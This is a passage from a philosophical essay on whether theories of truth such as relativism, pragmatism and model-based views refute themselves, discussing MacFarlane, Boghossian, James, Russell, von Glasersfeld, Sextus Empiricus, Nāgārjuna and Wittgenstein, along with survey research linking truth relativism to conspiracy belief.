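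That is correct, but it does not produce a contradiction. Erginel's objection relies on the idea that relativists must treat all perspectives as equal. Mitchell agrees that they must in *Is Global Truth-Relativism Self-Refuting?*, but Legenhausen (2017) disagrees in *Paradox and Relativism*. "All perspectives are absolutely equal" would be an absolute truth, so a consistent relativist should not assert it. Relativists may prefer their own perspective, as long as they add that it is better only relative to some perspective. They can therefore admit that they are describing the dispute from their own side, but they can no longer act as neutral judges who tell both parties that each is right.

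Lockie (2003) argues in *Relativism and Reflexivity* that relativists never arrive at a definite thesis if they say that relativism is true only in their own perspective. That statement is also a claim about all perspectives. If it is true in all of them, there is an absolute truth. If not, relativists have to say that the statement too is true only in their perspective, and the same question arises again.

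At each stage, Lockie assumes that if relativism is correct about perspectives, a corresponding claim must be true within every one of them. A relativist can reject this for the same reason as Hales's assumption. Lockie also complains that relativism makes a claim about all perspectives, yet relativists say they can speak only from their own. This is harder to answer. Relativists can reply that people often describe distant places without leaving home. But those people take their descriptions to be true of those places, not just true at home, and a relativist cannot say this without qualification.

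### MacFarlane's contexts of assessment

The philosopher John MacFarlane offers the best-developed recent version of relativism. He distinguishes the context of use, in which someone makes a claim, from the context of assessment, in which someone judges whether the claim is true. The two contexts can involve different people, or the same person at different times.

Suppose a child who hates spicy food says, "Lamb curry isn't delicious." Twenty years later, the same person loves it. On MacFarlane's account, what the child said is true as assessed by the child and false as assessed by the adult, although neither the claim nor the curry has changed. The adult can therefore say, "I was wrong about curry", and take the claim back. If the child had only meant "I don't like lamb curry", the adult would have nothing to take back, because that was true. And if two people arguing about curry were each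 only describing their own tastes, it would be hard to explain why they disagree.

The truth of many claims depends on the context in which they are used, but truth is relative in MacFarlane's sense only if it also depends on who is assessing the claim. Erginel repeats MacFarlane's example "There are six billion people in the world", which was roughly true in 1999 and is false today. Anyone who now considers whether a person who said this in 1999 spoke truly should reach the same answer, whatever their own standards, so the claim's truth is not relative in this sense.

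Mitchell states a version that covers all claims. A sentence used in one context and assessed from another is true if and only if what it expresses in the context of use is true given the world of that context and the assessor's standards. This would apply to "the moon has craters" as well as to remarks about food. It would also apply to the theory itself, so whether MacFarlane's account of truth is true would depend partly on the standards of the person assessing it.

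Legenhausen separates two theses a relativist might hold. The first is that every claim is true only relative to a context, and the second is that every claim is true relative to some contexts and false relative to others. The first does not imply the second, because a claim might be true relative to every context. A relativist who accepts only the first can therefore avoid contradiction by holding that relativism itself is true relative to every context. This has much the same drawback as Hales's weaker principle. If "the moon has craters" is true relative to every context, mentioning contexts adds little. Legenhausen argues that even the second thesis is consistent if the relation between contexts need not be symmetric or transitive, as the models above suggest. But he does not defend it as plausible, and he notes that relativists like MacFarlane rely on evidence about how people talk and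 retract what they said. Such evidence may support relativism about taste, but people do not talk about the moon's craters the way they talk about taste.

### Boghossian's regress

Suppose a relativist says that "snow is white" is true for Anna. Burnyeat thought this claim about Anna had to be absolutely true. Lockie quotes Burnyeat's principle that "x is F" is relatively true for someone when "x is F for that person" is absolutely true. On this principle, there would be an enormous number of absolute truths about what is true for whom.

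Kölbel's account of relativism has a similar difficulty. He compares relativism about truth with Einstein's discovery that whether two events are simultaneous depends on a frame of reference. He takes a relativist to say that truth depends on a perspective and to deny that only one perspective is correct. But everyone can agree on whether two events are simultaneous in a specified frame. Boghossian's *Three Kinds of Relativism* distinguishes the discovery that a property depends on something unexpected, as in physics, from the view that judgments can have only relative truth. A relativist about all truth needs the second view, and so has to deny that "'snow is white' is true for Anna" is absolutely true.

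If every truth is true only for someone, then it must be true for someone that snow is white for Anna, and that claim must in turn be true for someone, and so on without end. In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Boghossian argues that the relativist's view therefore makes it impossible to say anything, because people would have to mean, as Legenhausen quotes him, "infinitary propositions that we could neither express nor understand". Boghossian thinks this is a better objection than the traditional charge of self-refutation, which he considers inconclusive.

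MacFarlane replies that when Anna says that snow is white, she makes a claim about snow, not about herself. "For herself" describes what she is *doing*, which is putting the claim forward as true for herself. Similarly, someone who whispers that snow is white says nothing about whispering. The meaning of Anna's words therefore contains no endless series of qualifications.

This seems to answer Boghossian. A relativist would still accept an endless series of further claims, but anyone who accepts T-In also gets an endless series of truths. Such a series is a problem only if each claim gets its meaning from the next, which MacFarlane denies. Relativists must accept that even statements about what is true for Anna are open to different assessments. From another perspective, it might be false that snow is white for Anna. They therefore cannot treat a list of who holds which standards as the neutral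 facts behind their theory.

### Whether "true for me" means more than "I believe it"

People often say "that may be true for you" when they mean only "you may believe that". If relativists mean nothing more, their view is consistent but dull, because nobody denies that people believe different things. Harvey Siegel, who charged that relativism is impossible to defend without giving it up, also asks what "true" means in "true for me". Relativists can't explain it with the ordinary notion of truth without relying on what they reject, and if they explain it as belief, they are no longer talking about truth.

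The philosopher Jack Meiland thought that asking what "true" means in "true for someone" made no more sense than asking what "cat" means in "cattle". Mitchell reports that Siegel finds the comparison unconvincing, because relativists are offering a theory of truth. Lockie adds that nobody starts from the "cat" in "cattle", "Catalans" and "Catholics" and proposes a theory of what the three have in common. When relativists say that one claim is true for Anna and another is true for Ben, they must mean something similar by "true" in both cases.

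Protagoras has a better answer on Erginel's interpretation, in which a belief is true for Socrates because it fits the facts of Socrates's private world. "True" then has its usual meaning, agreement with the facts, and only the facts vary from person to person. So "true for Socrates" does not mean "Socrates believes it", although Socrates believes exactly what is true for him. But each person must then have a separate world, with its own facts about craters and torture as well as cold winds. In the *Theaetetus*, Plato supports the doctrine with the theory that nothing has qualities on its own and that qualities arise when a perceiver meets an object. This is somewhat plausible for a cold wind, but much less so for craters that formed before there were any perceivers.

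MacFarlane separates truth from belief more clearly. Suppose someone who has never tried lamb curry is convinced that it is delicious, then tries it and hates it. By their own standards of taste, the claim was false even while they believed it, so "true as assessed by me" does not mean "I believe it". Mitchell adds that relative truth can do much of what truth ordinarily does in assertion, such as giving people a reason to withdraw claims that turn out to be false.

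This reply works well for taste because a person's likes and dislikes are different from their beliefs about food. It is unclear what could take the place of likes and dislikes when the claim is about the moon's craters. If the standards are the assessor's beliefs about the moon, then "true for me" does just mean "I believe it". If they are the methods of the assessor's culture, such as telescopes or sacred texts, people can misapply them and so be wrong by their own standards. But "true by our methods" then seems to mean that our methods support the claim, and a method can support a false claim. Siegel's objection is therefore stronger against relativism about everything than against relativism about taste.

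### What consistency costs

Relativism about truth can be consistent even when it applies to itself. In *A Companion to Relativism*, edited by Hales, Kölbel concludes that self-refutation objections pose little threat to a relativism about everything if it can avoid certain more basic difficulties. But each way of avoiding contradiction gives up something that made relativism attractive or interesting. A relativist who exempts the doctrine from itself accepts an absolute truth about all perspectives, and has to explain why no one could find others. A relativist who says only that whatever is true is true in some perspective has not yet disagreed with an absolutist. To disagree, a relativist can say that nearly every claim, including this one, is true in some perspectives and untrue in others. But then absolutism is also true in some perspectives, and absolutists who occupy them are not mistaken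 by their own standards.

This makes it hard to see why an absolutist should change their mind. Hales describes the problem as a dilemma, much like the one Nagel poses for people who call everything subjective. Either relativists argue from a neutral standpoint, which they say does not exist, or they argue from their own, and their opponents can ignore them. A related objection is that relativists cannot seriously assert their view, because assertions are supposed to convey information. Kölbel replies that listeners can learn from a speaker if they have reason to think the speaker's perspective is relevantly similar to their own. Arguments can work the same way, since a relativist and an absolutist may share enough logic and enough beliefs for one to persuade the other. Where they do not, the relativist can still try to change the absolutist's perspective. Protagoras describes the work of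 a wise person this way in the *Theaetetus*, saying that such a person makes things appear better to others without claiming to give them truer beliefs.

A consistent view may also be hard to understand. The Notre Dame reviewer sees how moral claims could be relative, if human interests make them true and those interests vary. But the reviewer cannot see how the claim that the mind survives the death of the body could be true in one perspective and false in another. Either a person will survive or they won't. Even if relativists can describe such a case without contradiction, they still have to explain how a perspective could affect what happens after someone dies.

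## The view that truth is only a useful model, applied to itself

Defenders of the usefulness account can ask what difference believing one thing or the other makes to people's lives, without appealing to perspectives. The American philosopher William James described the true as "whatever proves itself to be good in the way of belief". He required more of a true belief than that it be comforting, although this remark on its own suggests that any comforting belief is true. People with similar views disagree about what a belief has to be useful for.

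### What counts as useful

In the lecture *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, James accepts the dictionary definition of truth as agreement with reality but asks what agreement is. It cannot always be copying. Someone can picture the face of a clock, but it is hard to see what a picture of its spring's "elasticity" would copy. James holds that an idea agrees with reality if it guides people successfully in dealing with reality. In his example, a starving man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow-path. If he thinks of a house at the end of it and follows the path, he saves his life. Such an idea "becomes true, is made true by events". James adds that "it is useful because it is true" and "it is true because it is useful" mean the same thing.

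Most beliefs never go through such a test, and it is enough that somebody could verify them. James compares them to banknotes, which people accept as long as nobody refuses them, although the system would collapse without any cash behind it. A new theory also has to fit both earlier truths and new observations, so people can't believe whatever they like. James lets taste decide only between theories that fit both equally well.

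Charles Sanders Peirce had a different view, although both men are often called founders of pragmatism. *A Framework for Validating IS Research Based on a Pluralist Account* (2017) quotes his definition of truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Investigators may eventually reject a belief that helps someone today. Truth in Peirce's sense therefore depends on where inquiry would end, not on what anyone now finds useful.

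Richard Rorty, a leading pragmatist of the late twentieth century, thought that there was little to say about truth. *Delirium Quantum* (2009) quotes a passage in which he sides with the earlier pragmatist John Dewey, who wanted philosophers to ask only whether beliefs are justified. According to Rorty, the world causes people's beliefs, but the beliefs do not represent it.

Ernst von Glasersfeld, in *An Introduction to Radical Constructivism*, distinguishes matching from fitting. Paint matches a wall if it has the same color. A key fits a lock if it opens it, and many differently shaped keys can open the same lock. His theory, radical constructivism, holds that knowledge fits people's experience in this way and does not have to match a world beyond experience, which people encounter only when their ideas fail.

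In *The Grand Design* (2010), the physicists Stephen Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow defend a view they call model-dependent realism. They imagine a goldfish looking out of a curved bowl. Objects moving in straight lines appear to it to follow curves, but it could still work out laws that predict their motion. Hawking and Mlodinow think it is pointless to ask whether the goldfish's model or ours is more real if both agree with observation. A more extreme view, found in online discussions, is that there are only models and no reality for them to describe, or "maps all the way down". People who hold this view treat the external world as one more model, worth using only when it helps predict observations.

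### The problem of the criterion

Some of these views begin from a real difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of the criterion. People seem to need a reliable method to pick out truths, but they also seem to need some truths to check which methods are reliable. Suppose someone has a box of thermometers that all give different readings. They could test them in boiling water, but only if they already knew what temperature water boils at, and people discovered that with thermometers. Von Glasersfeld borrows a version of the problem from the ancient sceptics. A person can check how an apple looks by touching or tasting it, but this only compares one perception with another, not with the apple as it is before anyone perceives it.

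Gordon Seidoh Worley, who wrote the essay *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, has also written a book on the problem, *Fundamental Uncertainty*. *Fundamental Uncertainty: Alternate Framework and Pointwise Reduction*, a review signed S.K., sets out the book's argument roughly as follows.

1. Nobody can be certain of any truth, because every method of finding truths relies on assumptions that it cannot establish without going in a circle.
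2. People manage by making practical assumptions, which lead them to believe claims that help them achieve their goals.
3. The truth that people can know is therefore not independent of them, but depends on what they care about.

S.K. mostly accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. What people know depends on where they direct their efforts. A sailors' chart, for example, may give many depths near the harbors and hardly any for the open ocean, because sailors care about not running aground. If they had cared about deep-sea fish, they would have measured elsewhere, but their interests had no effect on how deep the water was. Worley's phrase "the truth that can be known" can refer either to which truths people come to know or to what makes those claims true, and the argument supports only a conclusion about which truths people come to know.

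Another reviewer, who writes as TAG, makes the related point in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty* that it is hard to show that truth depends on what people care about if truth is correspondence to reality and is kept separate from usefulness. Worley would reply that he rejects correspondence. But then the third step relies on that rejection, which the problem of the criterion does not justify. The problem is about how people can recognize truths, and it arises even for someone who thinks that truth has nothing to do with usefulness.

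TAG also thinks that uncertainty is much worse in some areas than in others. Practical knowledge is the easiest to confirm, because a person who can do something knows how to do it. Even circular reasoning can have some value. Someone who trusts observation because it has worked before is at least starting from evidence, unlike someone who argues "P, therefore P", which can prove anything. For example, if most of the thermometers agree with one another, and with what ice and steam feel like, that is some reason to trust them, because they might have disagreed.

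Moving from truth to usefulness does not avoid the problem of the criterion, however. To learn that an assumption helped them reach a goal, people also need a reliable method for finding out what they assumed, what they wanted and what happened. If the problem prevents anyone from knowing that water boils at a certain temperature, it should also prevent them from knowing that the belief about boiling was useful.

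### A theory that claims only to be useful

Von Glasersfeld applies his theory to itself. In *Knowing without Metaphysics* (1991), he writes that he would contradict one of his own principles if he claimed that constructivism truly describes an objective state of affairs. He calls it "a different way of thinking", whose value will depend mainly on its usefulness. He criticizes those he calls "trivial" constructivists for treating everyone else's knowledge as a construction while never doubting the objectivity of their own. He also complains that the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, who regarded many scientific concepts as useful fictions, made an exception for the theory of evolution.

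This avoids contradiction, but it leaves von Glasersfeld with little argument against the many realists who find realism useful. One commenter on *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* describes debugging software by looking for the difference between how they think the program works and how it actually works. It would be strange to advise programmers to give up this distinction. If many keys can open the same lock, then realism and constructivism may both work, and von Glasersfeld cannot object that realism fails to match reality.

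He can say that constructivism works better for certain purposes. His example is early education, where he reports encouraging signs of success. This is a sensible argument, but a realist could adopt the same teaching methods on the grounds that children really do learn by building concepts for themselves. The report of success also seems to be a claim about what happened in classrooms. If it is only another useful way of thinking, it gives a skeptical teacher no reason to expect the methods to work.

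*Knowing without Metaphysics* also makes bolder claims, such as that nobody can know the world as it is in itself, and that the main objections to constructivism rest on gross misinterpretation. If these claims offer only usefulness, a realist who does not find them useful can ignore them. If von Glasersfeld means that they are correct whether or not anyone finds them useful, they are exceptions to his theory.

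Von Glasersfeld's best option is to argue from the realists' own standard. They say that knowledge must match the world, and he can challenge them to show that any of theirs does. Like the ancient sceptics, he can do this without accepting the standard himself. The challenge is serious, but it concerns knowledge. He insists that constructivism "deals with knowing not with being" and that he has never denied the existence of a real world. His theory therefore allows for objective truths, as long as nobody claims to recognize them.

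Worley has more trouble than von Glasersfeld keeping to his own standard. He holds that beliefs are true to the extent that they predict experience, and he recommends dropping the assumption of an external territory because every extra assumption makes it "strictly more likely that we're mistaken". But suppose two people make the same predictions, and only one of them believes in an external world. On Worley's account, their beliefs are equally true, so the extra assumption cannot have made anyone more likely to be mistaken. The warning makes sense only if people can be mistaken about something besides their predictions. Worley also objects that the assumption confuses people, and this practical reason does fit his account. But it depends on how the assumption affects people's thinking, and the programmer finds it helpful.

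### Russell's regress

Bertrand Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, recalls paraphrasing James's view as "a truth is anything which it pays to believe". Pragmatists called this a gross misrepresentation, but Russell never understood what else James's words could mean. One objection associated with Russell is that the view leads to a regress. Suppose "*p* is true" means "it is useful to believe *p*". If someone finds that it is useful to believe *p*, a listener can ask whether that is true. By the definition, the listener is asking whether it is useful to believe that it is useful to believe *p*. If the answer is yes, the listener can ask whether that answer is true, and so on without end.

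The endless series of truths that T-In produces from "snow is white" is harmless, because the color of snow determines whether all of them hold or none do.

Claims about usefulness do not always agree in this way. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a sugar pill, and the patient believes that it contains a painkiller. The belief is false but useful, because expecting relief eases the pain. Now suppose the patient comes to believe that it is *useful to believe* that the pill contains a painkiller. This is an odd thing to think about a real painkiller, so the patient begins to suspect that the pill is a dummy, and the relief wears off. Some people reportedly feel better even after taking pills they know to be dummies, but this patient doesn't. If *p* is the claim that the pill contains a painkiller, the results are as follows.

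| Claim | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| *p* | No |
| It is true that *p* | No |
| It is true that it is true that *p* | No |
| It is useful for the patient to believe that *p* | Yes |
| It is useful for the patient to believe that it is useful to believe that *p* | No |

If truth is usefulness to the patient, it is true that the pill contains a painkiller, but it is not true that this is true. "Useful to believe" breaks both rules that Mackie used in his proofs. It breaks T-Out because the belief about the pill is useful although the pill contains only sugar. It breaks T-In because there are many facts that nobody would benefit from believing. The sentence "This sentence is not useful to believe" raises a different problem, more like that of the Liar sentence. The pill case also raises the question of whose benefit counts. A nurse deciding how much of another drug is safe could do great harm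 by believing that the pill contains a painkiller. The claim would then be true for the patient and false for the nurse, which would turn the usefulness account into a form of relativism.

A defender of the usefulness account can refuse to continue Russell's regress. The claim that a belief eases someone's pain is about pain, and one can make it without adding that it is true. MacFarlane made a similar point in answer to Boghossian's regress. The point is fair, so Russell's regress does not make the usefulness account meaningless. But a defender who stops there assumes that the belief does ease the pain, whether or not anyone would benefit from thinking so. By the truth schema, it is then true that the belief eases the pain, and this truth is not a matter of what is useful to believe. If there are such truths about pain, it is hard to see why there should be none about what the pill contains.

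The defender could also say that whether the belief eases the pain depends only on whether it is useful to think so. Then, if a doctor earns a good living from a worthless treatment and so benefits from believing that it helps, it would be true that it helps. Whether the doctor benefits would depend in turn on whether that is useful to believe. A trial result could count against the treatment only if it was useful to believe that the trial had that result. This would be an odd outcome for pragmatism, since James usually asked what practical difference a belief makes.

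Someone who says that there are only maps faces the same choice. On this view, a good map predicts observations. If an observation is only another map, it can differ from the prediction, but there is no reason to trust the observation over the prediction. If an observation is more than a map, then there is something besides maps.

### How pragmatists can reply

James could say that the pill is an unfair example. He said the true is what is expedient "in the long run and on the whole", and the patient's belief will not stay expedient. It will stop helping when the pain gets worse, and it will conflict with a laboratory test. James said that new beliefs must fit earlier truths and new observations.

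This is a much better standard than comfort, but it makes truth depend on what would happen if people tested a belief. Whether a laboratory test would find sugar does not depend on whether anyone finds it useful to think so. James seems to accept this in other cases. In *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, he says that the hundredth decimal of π is already determined, even if nobody has computed it, and that people who need it will need the right one. He also imagines a "rationalist" who objects that the belief that a thing on the wall is a clock is already true, even if nobody ever checks. James holds that a belief need only be *verifiable*, which comes close to conceding the point, because the clock's hidden works would make the check succeed.

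In the cow-path example, the man's belief saves him because there is a house at the end of the path. If there had been no house, but a passing truck had rescued him where the path crossed a road, the belief would have been just as useful to him, but false. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom *Against All Likelihood* (2026) quotes, says that a false belief may bring success once, but that the success is "not robust", because the belief will fail people in other situations where they might act on it. True beliefs are useful for almost any purpose. This explanation treats usefulness as separate from truth, though it usually follows from it. If "useful because true" meant the same as "true because useful", as James says, neither truth nor usefulness could explain the other.

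Russell had complained that people who believe that other people exist do not merely believe that it is useful to think so. In *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), James agreed. A belief is about its object, and only the philosopher who studies the belief talks about how it works. The man on the cow-path is thinking about a house, not about the advantages of thinking about houses. This answers Russell's complaint about what believers have in mind, but it leaves open whether the philosopher's own statements about how beliefs work are true because of how those statements work or because beliefs do work that way.

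A physicist's version of the view treats truth as an idealization. *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism* (2014) compares it to a frictionless plane, which is useful in physics although nobody will ever find one. The comparison explains why scientists might aim at truth without expecting to reach it. But engineers can use frictionless planes safely only if they know something about real surfaces, such as that ice has less friction than sandpaper. If every claim were an idealization, including that one, nobody could tell a helpful idealization from a harmful one. James argued along similar lines to the physicist that because common sense, science and philosophy all fall short of the truth, people have no definite notion of what "truth" means. Russell replied in *Philosophical Essays* (1910) that a plum tart, a damson tart and a gooseberry tart may all be insufficiently sweet. This does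 not show that people have no clear idea of sweetness, because without one they could hardly judge the tarts insufficiently sweet.

Hawking and Mlodinow's standard, agreement with observation, is harder to criticize in this way because it includes every possible observation. The difficult cases for them are pairs of models that agree about everything observable but disagree about something else, such as the uranium that nobody could ever inspect. Hawking and Mlodinow can say that neither model is more real than the other, while a realist will normally say that one of them is wrong. Applying model-dependent realism to itself does not settle this dispute, because it predicts no observations, and so its own standard gives no reason to prefer it to ordinary realism.

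### Truth and a community's norms

Some people influenced by pragmatism look to the community to decide what is useful or justified. A single patient may benefit from a false belief, but a whole profession is less likely to accept one after careful discussion. This suggests that a statement is true if the norms of one's community warrant asserting it.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against this view in "Why Reason Can't Be Naturalized" (1982). He considers the theory that a statement is true only if the norms of modern European and American culture warrant asserting it. Those norms do not warrant asserting the theory itself, because most people who follow them would reject it and there is no accepted procedure for establishing it. So if the theory is true, then by its own standard it is not true.

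Putnam recognized that the argument depends on a community's actual norms. In a totalitarian society that required everyone to equate truth with its norms, the theory would meet its own standard for truth, so it is not a contradiction like "John knows that John knows nothing". But the argument has force because the norms of most communities allow a person to say, "We all accept this, and we have followed every rule, but it could still be false." Doctors once had the full support of their profession when they bled patients with fevers, and a later doctor can say that bleeding did not help without accusing them of breaking the profession's rules. People who follow these norms distinguish between what the norms support and what is true, so they cannot equate the two without breaking the norms.

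Rorty can escape because he does not define truth as agreement with a community's norms, or as anything else. He accepts that a justified belief may not be true, and takes this as a warning that a future audience may have better reasons to reject it. The reasons have to be better because a future audience might also reject a justified and true belief about today's events if a government burned the archives and rewrote the textbooks. Rorty would say that such an audience is not an improvement by our standards. This will not satisfy readers who want to know whether the audience would also be wrong about the events.

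The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas once held a more ambitious version, in which truth was what people would agree on in an unlimited debate free from pressure. Peirce's definition is similar. *A Framework for Validating IS Research Based on a Pluralist Account* reports that Habermas later gave this up and distinguished the truth of a proposition from its rational assertibility, even in nearly ideal conditions. One reason to distinguish them is that the evidence for some questions has disappeared. Julius Caesar either sneezed on the morning of his tenth birthday or he didn't, but no amount of debate would lead investigators to agree on which.

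### Whether the view is useful to believe

In *Philosophical Essays*, Russell also complained that pragmatists judge theories by how well they work but never apply this test to the theory that pragmatism is wrong. If that theory worked best, pragmatists would have to accept it by their own standard.

1. A claim is true if and only if it is useful to believe. (This is the usefulness account.)
2. It is useful to believe that truth does not depend on usefulness. (This is the result of the competition.)
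3. It is therefore true that truth does not depend on usefulness. (This follows from lines 1 and 2.)
4. Therefore, truth does not depend on usefulness. (This follows from line 3 by T-Out.)

Line 4 contradicts line 1. A pragmatist could resolve the contradiction by rejecting T-Out, and the sugar pill is a reason to do so, but "it is true that the pill contains a painkiller" would then no longer tell anyone what is in the pill. It is more natural to deny line 2. Psychologists can investigate whether line 2 is correct, since that depends on what happens to people who believe one thing or the other.

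The closest evidence comes from surveys about a related view, that truth is relative. The psychologists Julia Aspernäs, Arvid Erlandsson and Artur Nilsson published two studies in 2023, with representative samples of 1,005 people in Sweden and 417 in the UK. Participants answered questions about what truth is, gave their opinions of conspiracy theories and judged nonsense sentences (Linköping University, 2023). The researchers distinguished subjectivism, the view that whatever a person feels to be true is true, from cultural relativism. The online magazine of the retailer Galaxus gives an example of a statement that measured cultural relativism: "A statement can be true in one culture and not in another."

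People who agreed more with subjectivism were more likely to find nonsense profound and to believe conspiracy theories. In the British study, this held after the researchers controlled for analytical thinking, open-mindedness, ideology and demographic differences, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Truth Relativism and its Ties to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*. The separate effect of cultural relativism went in the opposite direction in Sweden and was not statistically significant in Britain. British subjectivists also tended to be more dogmatic, which surprised the researchers, since people who think everyone has their own truth might be expected to tolerate other people's.

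Aspernäs, Nilsson and Erlandsson (2025), in *The role of truth relativist and realist views in bullshit receptivity*, found the same correlations. Relativists were also more willing to share false claims about science and less willing to share accurate ones, while people who believed in objective truth shared fewer false ones. In the United States, Garrett and Weeks (2017), in *Epistemic beliefs’ role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation*, found that a conviction that "facts" are politically constructed helps predict belief in conspiracy theories.

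These correlations do not show that believing in relative truth makes people gullible. People who believe a conspiracy theory could instead start to say that truth is personal when experts contradict them. A third factor could also produce both. *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality* links such views about truth to a general tendency to put one's own interests above other people's. The correlations could also come from how people answer surveys. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition* suggests that some respondents may agree with whatever they read, and Williams, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Do you really believe that?*, discuss evidence that some people who endorse conspiracy theories in surveys are not sincere.

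An experiment would be more informative, but it is hard to change what people think about truth. Aspernäs and colleagues tried to do so to test for a causal effect, but largely failed. *How Epistemic Beliefs about Climate Change Predict Climate Change Conspiracy Beliefs* describes a similar failure. Participants read a text that presented knowledge about climate change as either settled or still evolving, and this had no effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. Many apparently read little of the text.

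Even a clear causal effect would count only indirectly against the usefulness account. Subjectivism, in these surveys, is the view that what feels true is true, and James would have rejected it because a belief can feel true without being useful. The surveys also measure whether people accept nonsense and conspiracy theories, not whether accepting them makes their lives worse. *What's wrong with misinformation?*, an essay on Brian Martin's website, observes that researchers in this field generally assume that they, or the authorities they rely on, can tell truth from falsehood. That assumption is reasonable for many conspiracy theories, but someone who equates truth with usefulness would first have to ask whether the theories are useful to the people who believe them. Vaccine refusal, which the work on the Dark Factor also connects with such views about truth, is closer to the kind of harm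 that would count against the usefulness account.

Better evidence might show that people do best if they believe in objective truth. Someone who equates truth with usefulness would then have to accept that belief as true. Realists could not take the evidence as proof of their view, because they think a useful belief may be false.

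## Questioning truth without asserting a thesis

Truth deniers, relativists and defenders of the usefulness account all make general claims, and a critic can apply each claim to itself. A person who makes no claim is not open to this criticism. Von Glasersfeld partly avoided making a claim by offering constructivism only as a useful way of thinking, but he still recommended it. The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus, the Indian Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna and the young Ludwig Wittgenstein went further. They wrote many sentences that look like claims but told readers not to take them as a theory.

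### Sextus Empiricus and the sceptical phrases

Sextus was a physician who probably lived around AD 200, and his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* is the fullest surviving account of ancient scepticism. He distinguishes sceptics, who are still looking for the truth, from people who think they have found it and people who declare that nobody can. When sceptics meet an argument, they set against it another that seems equally strong, and so they suspend judgment.

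They describe this state with phrases such as "no more this than that" and "I determine nothing". An opponent will ask whether someone who says "I determine nothing" has determined at least that. Sextus replies that the phrases also apply to themselves. He compares them to the statement "everything is false", which implies that it is false too, and to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with what they flush out.

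The sceptics argued that there is no such thing as proof. Critics replied that if this argument is a proof, then proof exists, and if it isn't, nobody has to accept it. Sextus answers that a reader can discard the argument after using it, just as someone can kick away a ladder after climbing it. The argument only has to offset the arguments in favor of proof, so that the reader stops feeling sure either way.

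If the phrases are not assertions, they must have some other use. Sextus says that "no more this than that" can stand in for a question, "Why this rather than that?", and questions are neither true nor false. Mostly, though, he says that sceptics report how things appear to them at the moment, as a chronicler would. This use less clearly avoids stating truths, since a person's report that honey appears sweet to them would naturally be called true if it does appear so. Burnyeat's explanation is that in these ancient debates "true" applied only to claims about how things really are, so a report of an appearance could not be called true. By T-In it can be, and a sceptic who reports appearances correctly states truths, although they are not truths about honey.

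Scholars disagree about how much a sceptic of this kind believes. Michael Frede argued that Sextus gives up only theories about the real nature of things and keeps ordinary beliefs, such as that it is daytime. Burnyeat thought that Sextus meant to give up all beliefs but could not. Honey can taste sweet to someone who has no opinion about whether it is sweet. But when two arguments "appear" equally strong to a sceptic, no taste or sight is involved, and the appearance is hard to tell apart from a belief that they are. On Frede's reading, Sextus has beliefs that could be objectively true, and even on Burnyeat's he has at least one belief in spite of himself.

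### Nāgārjuna's reply that he has no thesis

Nāgārjuna, who probably lived around AD 200, held that all things are empty. He meant that nothing has an intrinsic nature, which is a nature that doesn't depend on causes, parts or concepts. In the *Vigrahavyāvartanī* ("The Dispeller of Disputes"), an opponent applies this to Nāgārjuna's own words. If everything is empty, so is the statement that everything is empty, and the opponent thinks that an empty statement cannot refute anything. If the statement is not empty, then not everything is empty.

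Nāgārjuna accepts that his words are empty but denies that this makes them powerless. A cart and a pot depend on their parts and causes, yet the cart carries wood and the pot holds water. Words can likewise function without an intrinsic nature. In verse 29, he adds that the opponent's criticism would apply to him if he had a thesis, but that he has none.

On his account, his words make something known. When Devadatta is out and someone says "Devadatta is not in the house", the speaker only lets others know that he is not there, and does not remove him from the house. In the same way, saying "things have no intrinsic nature" does not take anything away from things. The comparison is a little awkward for verse 29, because "Devadatta is not in the house" is an ordinary assertion that would be false if he were in the house.

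Some Tibetan commentators took the verse literally and concluded that followers of Nāgārjuna hold no position at all and only draw absurd consequences from what other people accept. Tsongkhapa, a Tibetan philosopher who died in 1419, thought this went too far. On his reading, Nāgārjuna has theses, but none with an intrinsic nature. Jan Westerhoff, who translated the work into English, similarly thinks that in this verse Nāgārjuna rejects the theory that theses are meaningful because they match a ready-made world.

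The philosopher Bimal Krishna Matilal explained Nāgārjuna with a distinction that supports the literal reading. Saying "I do not promise to come" is different from saying "I promise not to come", because the first is not a promise. Likewise, declining to assert that things have intrinsic natures is different from asserting that they have none. But Nāgārjuna does write that things are empty, and defends this with examples, so Tsongkhapa's reading fits more of the text. On that reading, Nāgārjuna does make a claim, and it is fair to test the claim by applying it to itself. It passes because it is empty like everything else, and being empty does not undermine it.

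### Wittgenstein's ladder

Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) contains a theory of how sentences have meaning. A sentence depicts a possible arrangement of things, and it is true if things are arranged that way. "The cat is on the mat" is meaningful because the cat might be there or might not. But a sentence about how language depicts the world does not depict an arrangement that might have been otherwise, so most of the book is nonsense by its own standard.

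Wittgenstein draws this conclusion in remark 6.54. He writes that anyone who understands him will use his sentences as steps, then recognize them as nonsensical, and must "throw away the ladder after he has climbed up it". He calls the sentences elucidations, and elsewhere in the book describes philosophy as an activity of making thoughts clear, not a set of doctrines. Yet in the preface he calls the truth of the book's thoughts "unassailable and definitive".

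On the traditional reading, which P. M. S. Hacker defends, the sentences are attempts to say what can only be shown, such as that language and the world share a logical form. The reader throws away the sentences but keeps the insight. Wittgenstein's friend Frank Ramsey had already mocked this idea by remarking that what we can't say, we can't whistle either. Cora Diamond and James Conant argue that the sentences are plain nonsense, like "piggly wiggle", with no hidden insight behind them. On their view, the sentences are meant to help readers discover that they only imagined they were understanding a theory. Hacker objects that this does not explain why Wittgenstein, in letters and later writings, kept treating parts of the book as serious views, some of them mistaken.

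Neither reading has Wittgenstein rejecting truth. He throws away a philosophical account of how sentences can be true, but "the cat is on the mat" is still true if the cat is on the mat. Diamond and Conant's reading shows how a person can change someone's mind with words that assert nothing, but the listener gives up a confusion rather than learning that something is true.

### The charge of performative contradiction

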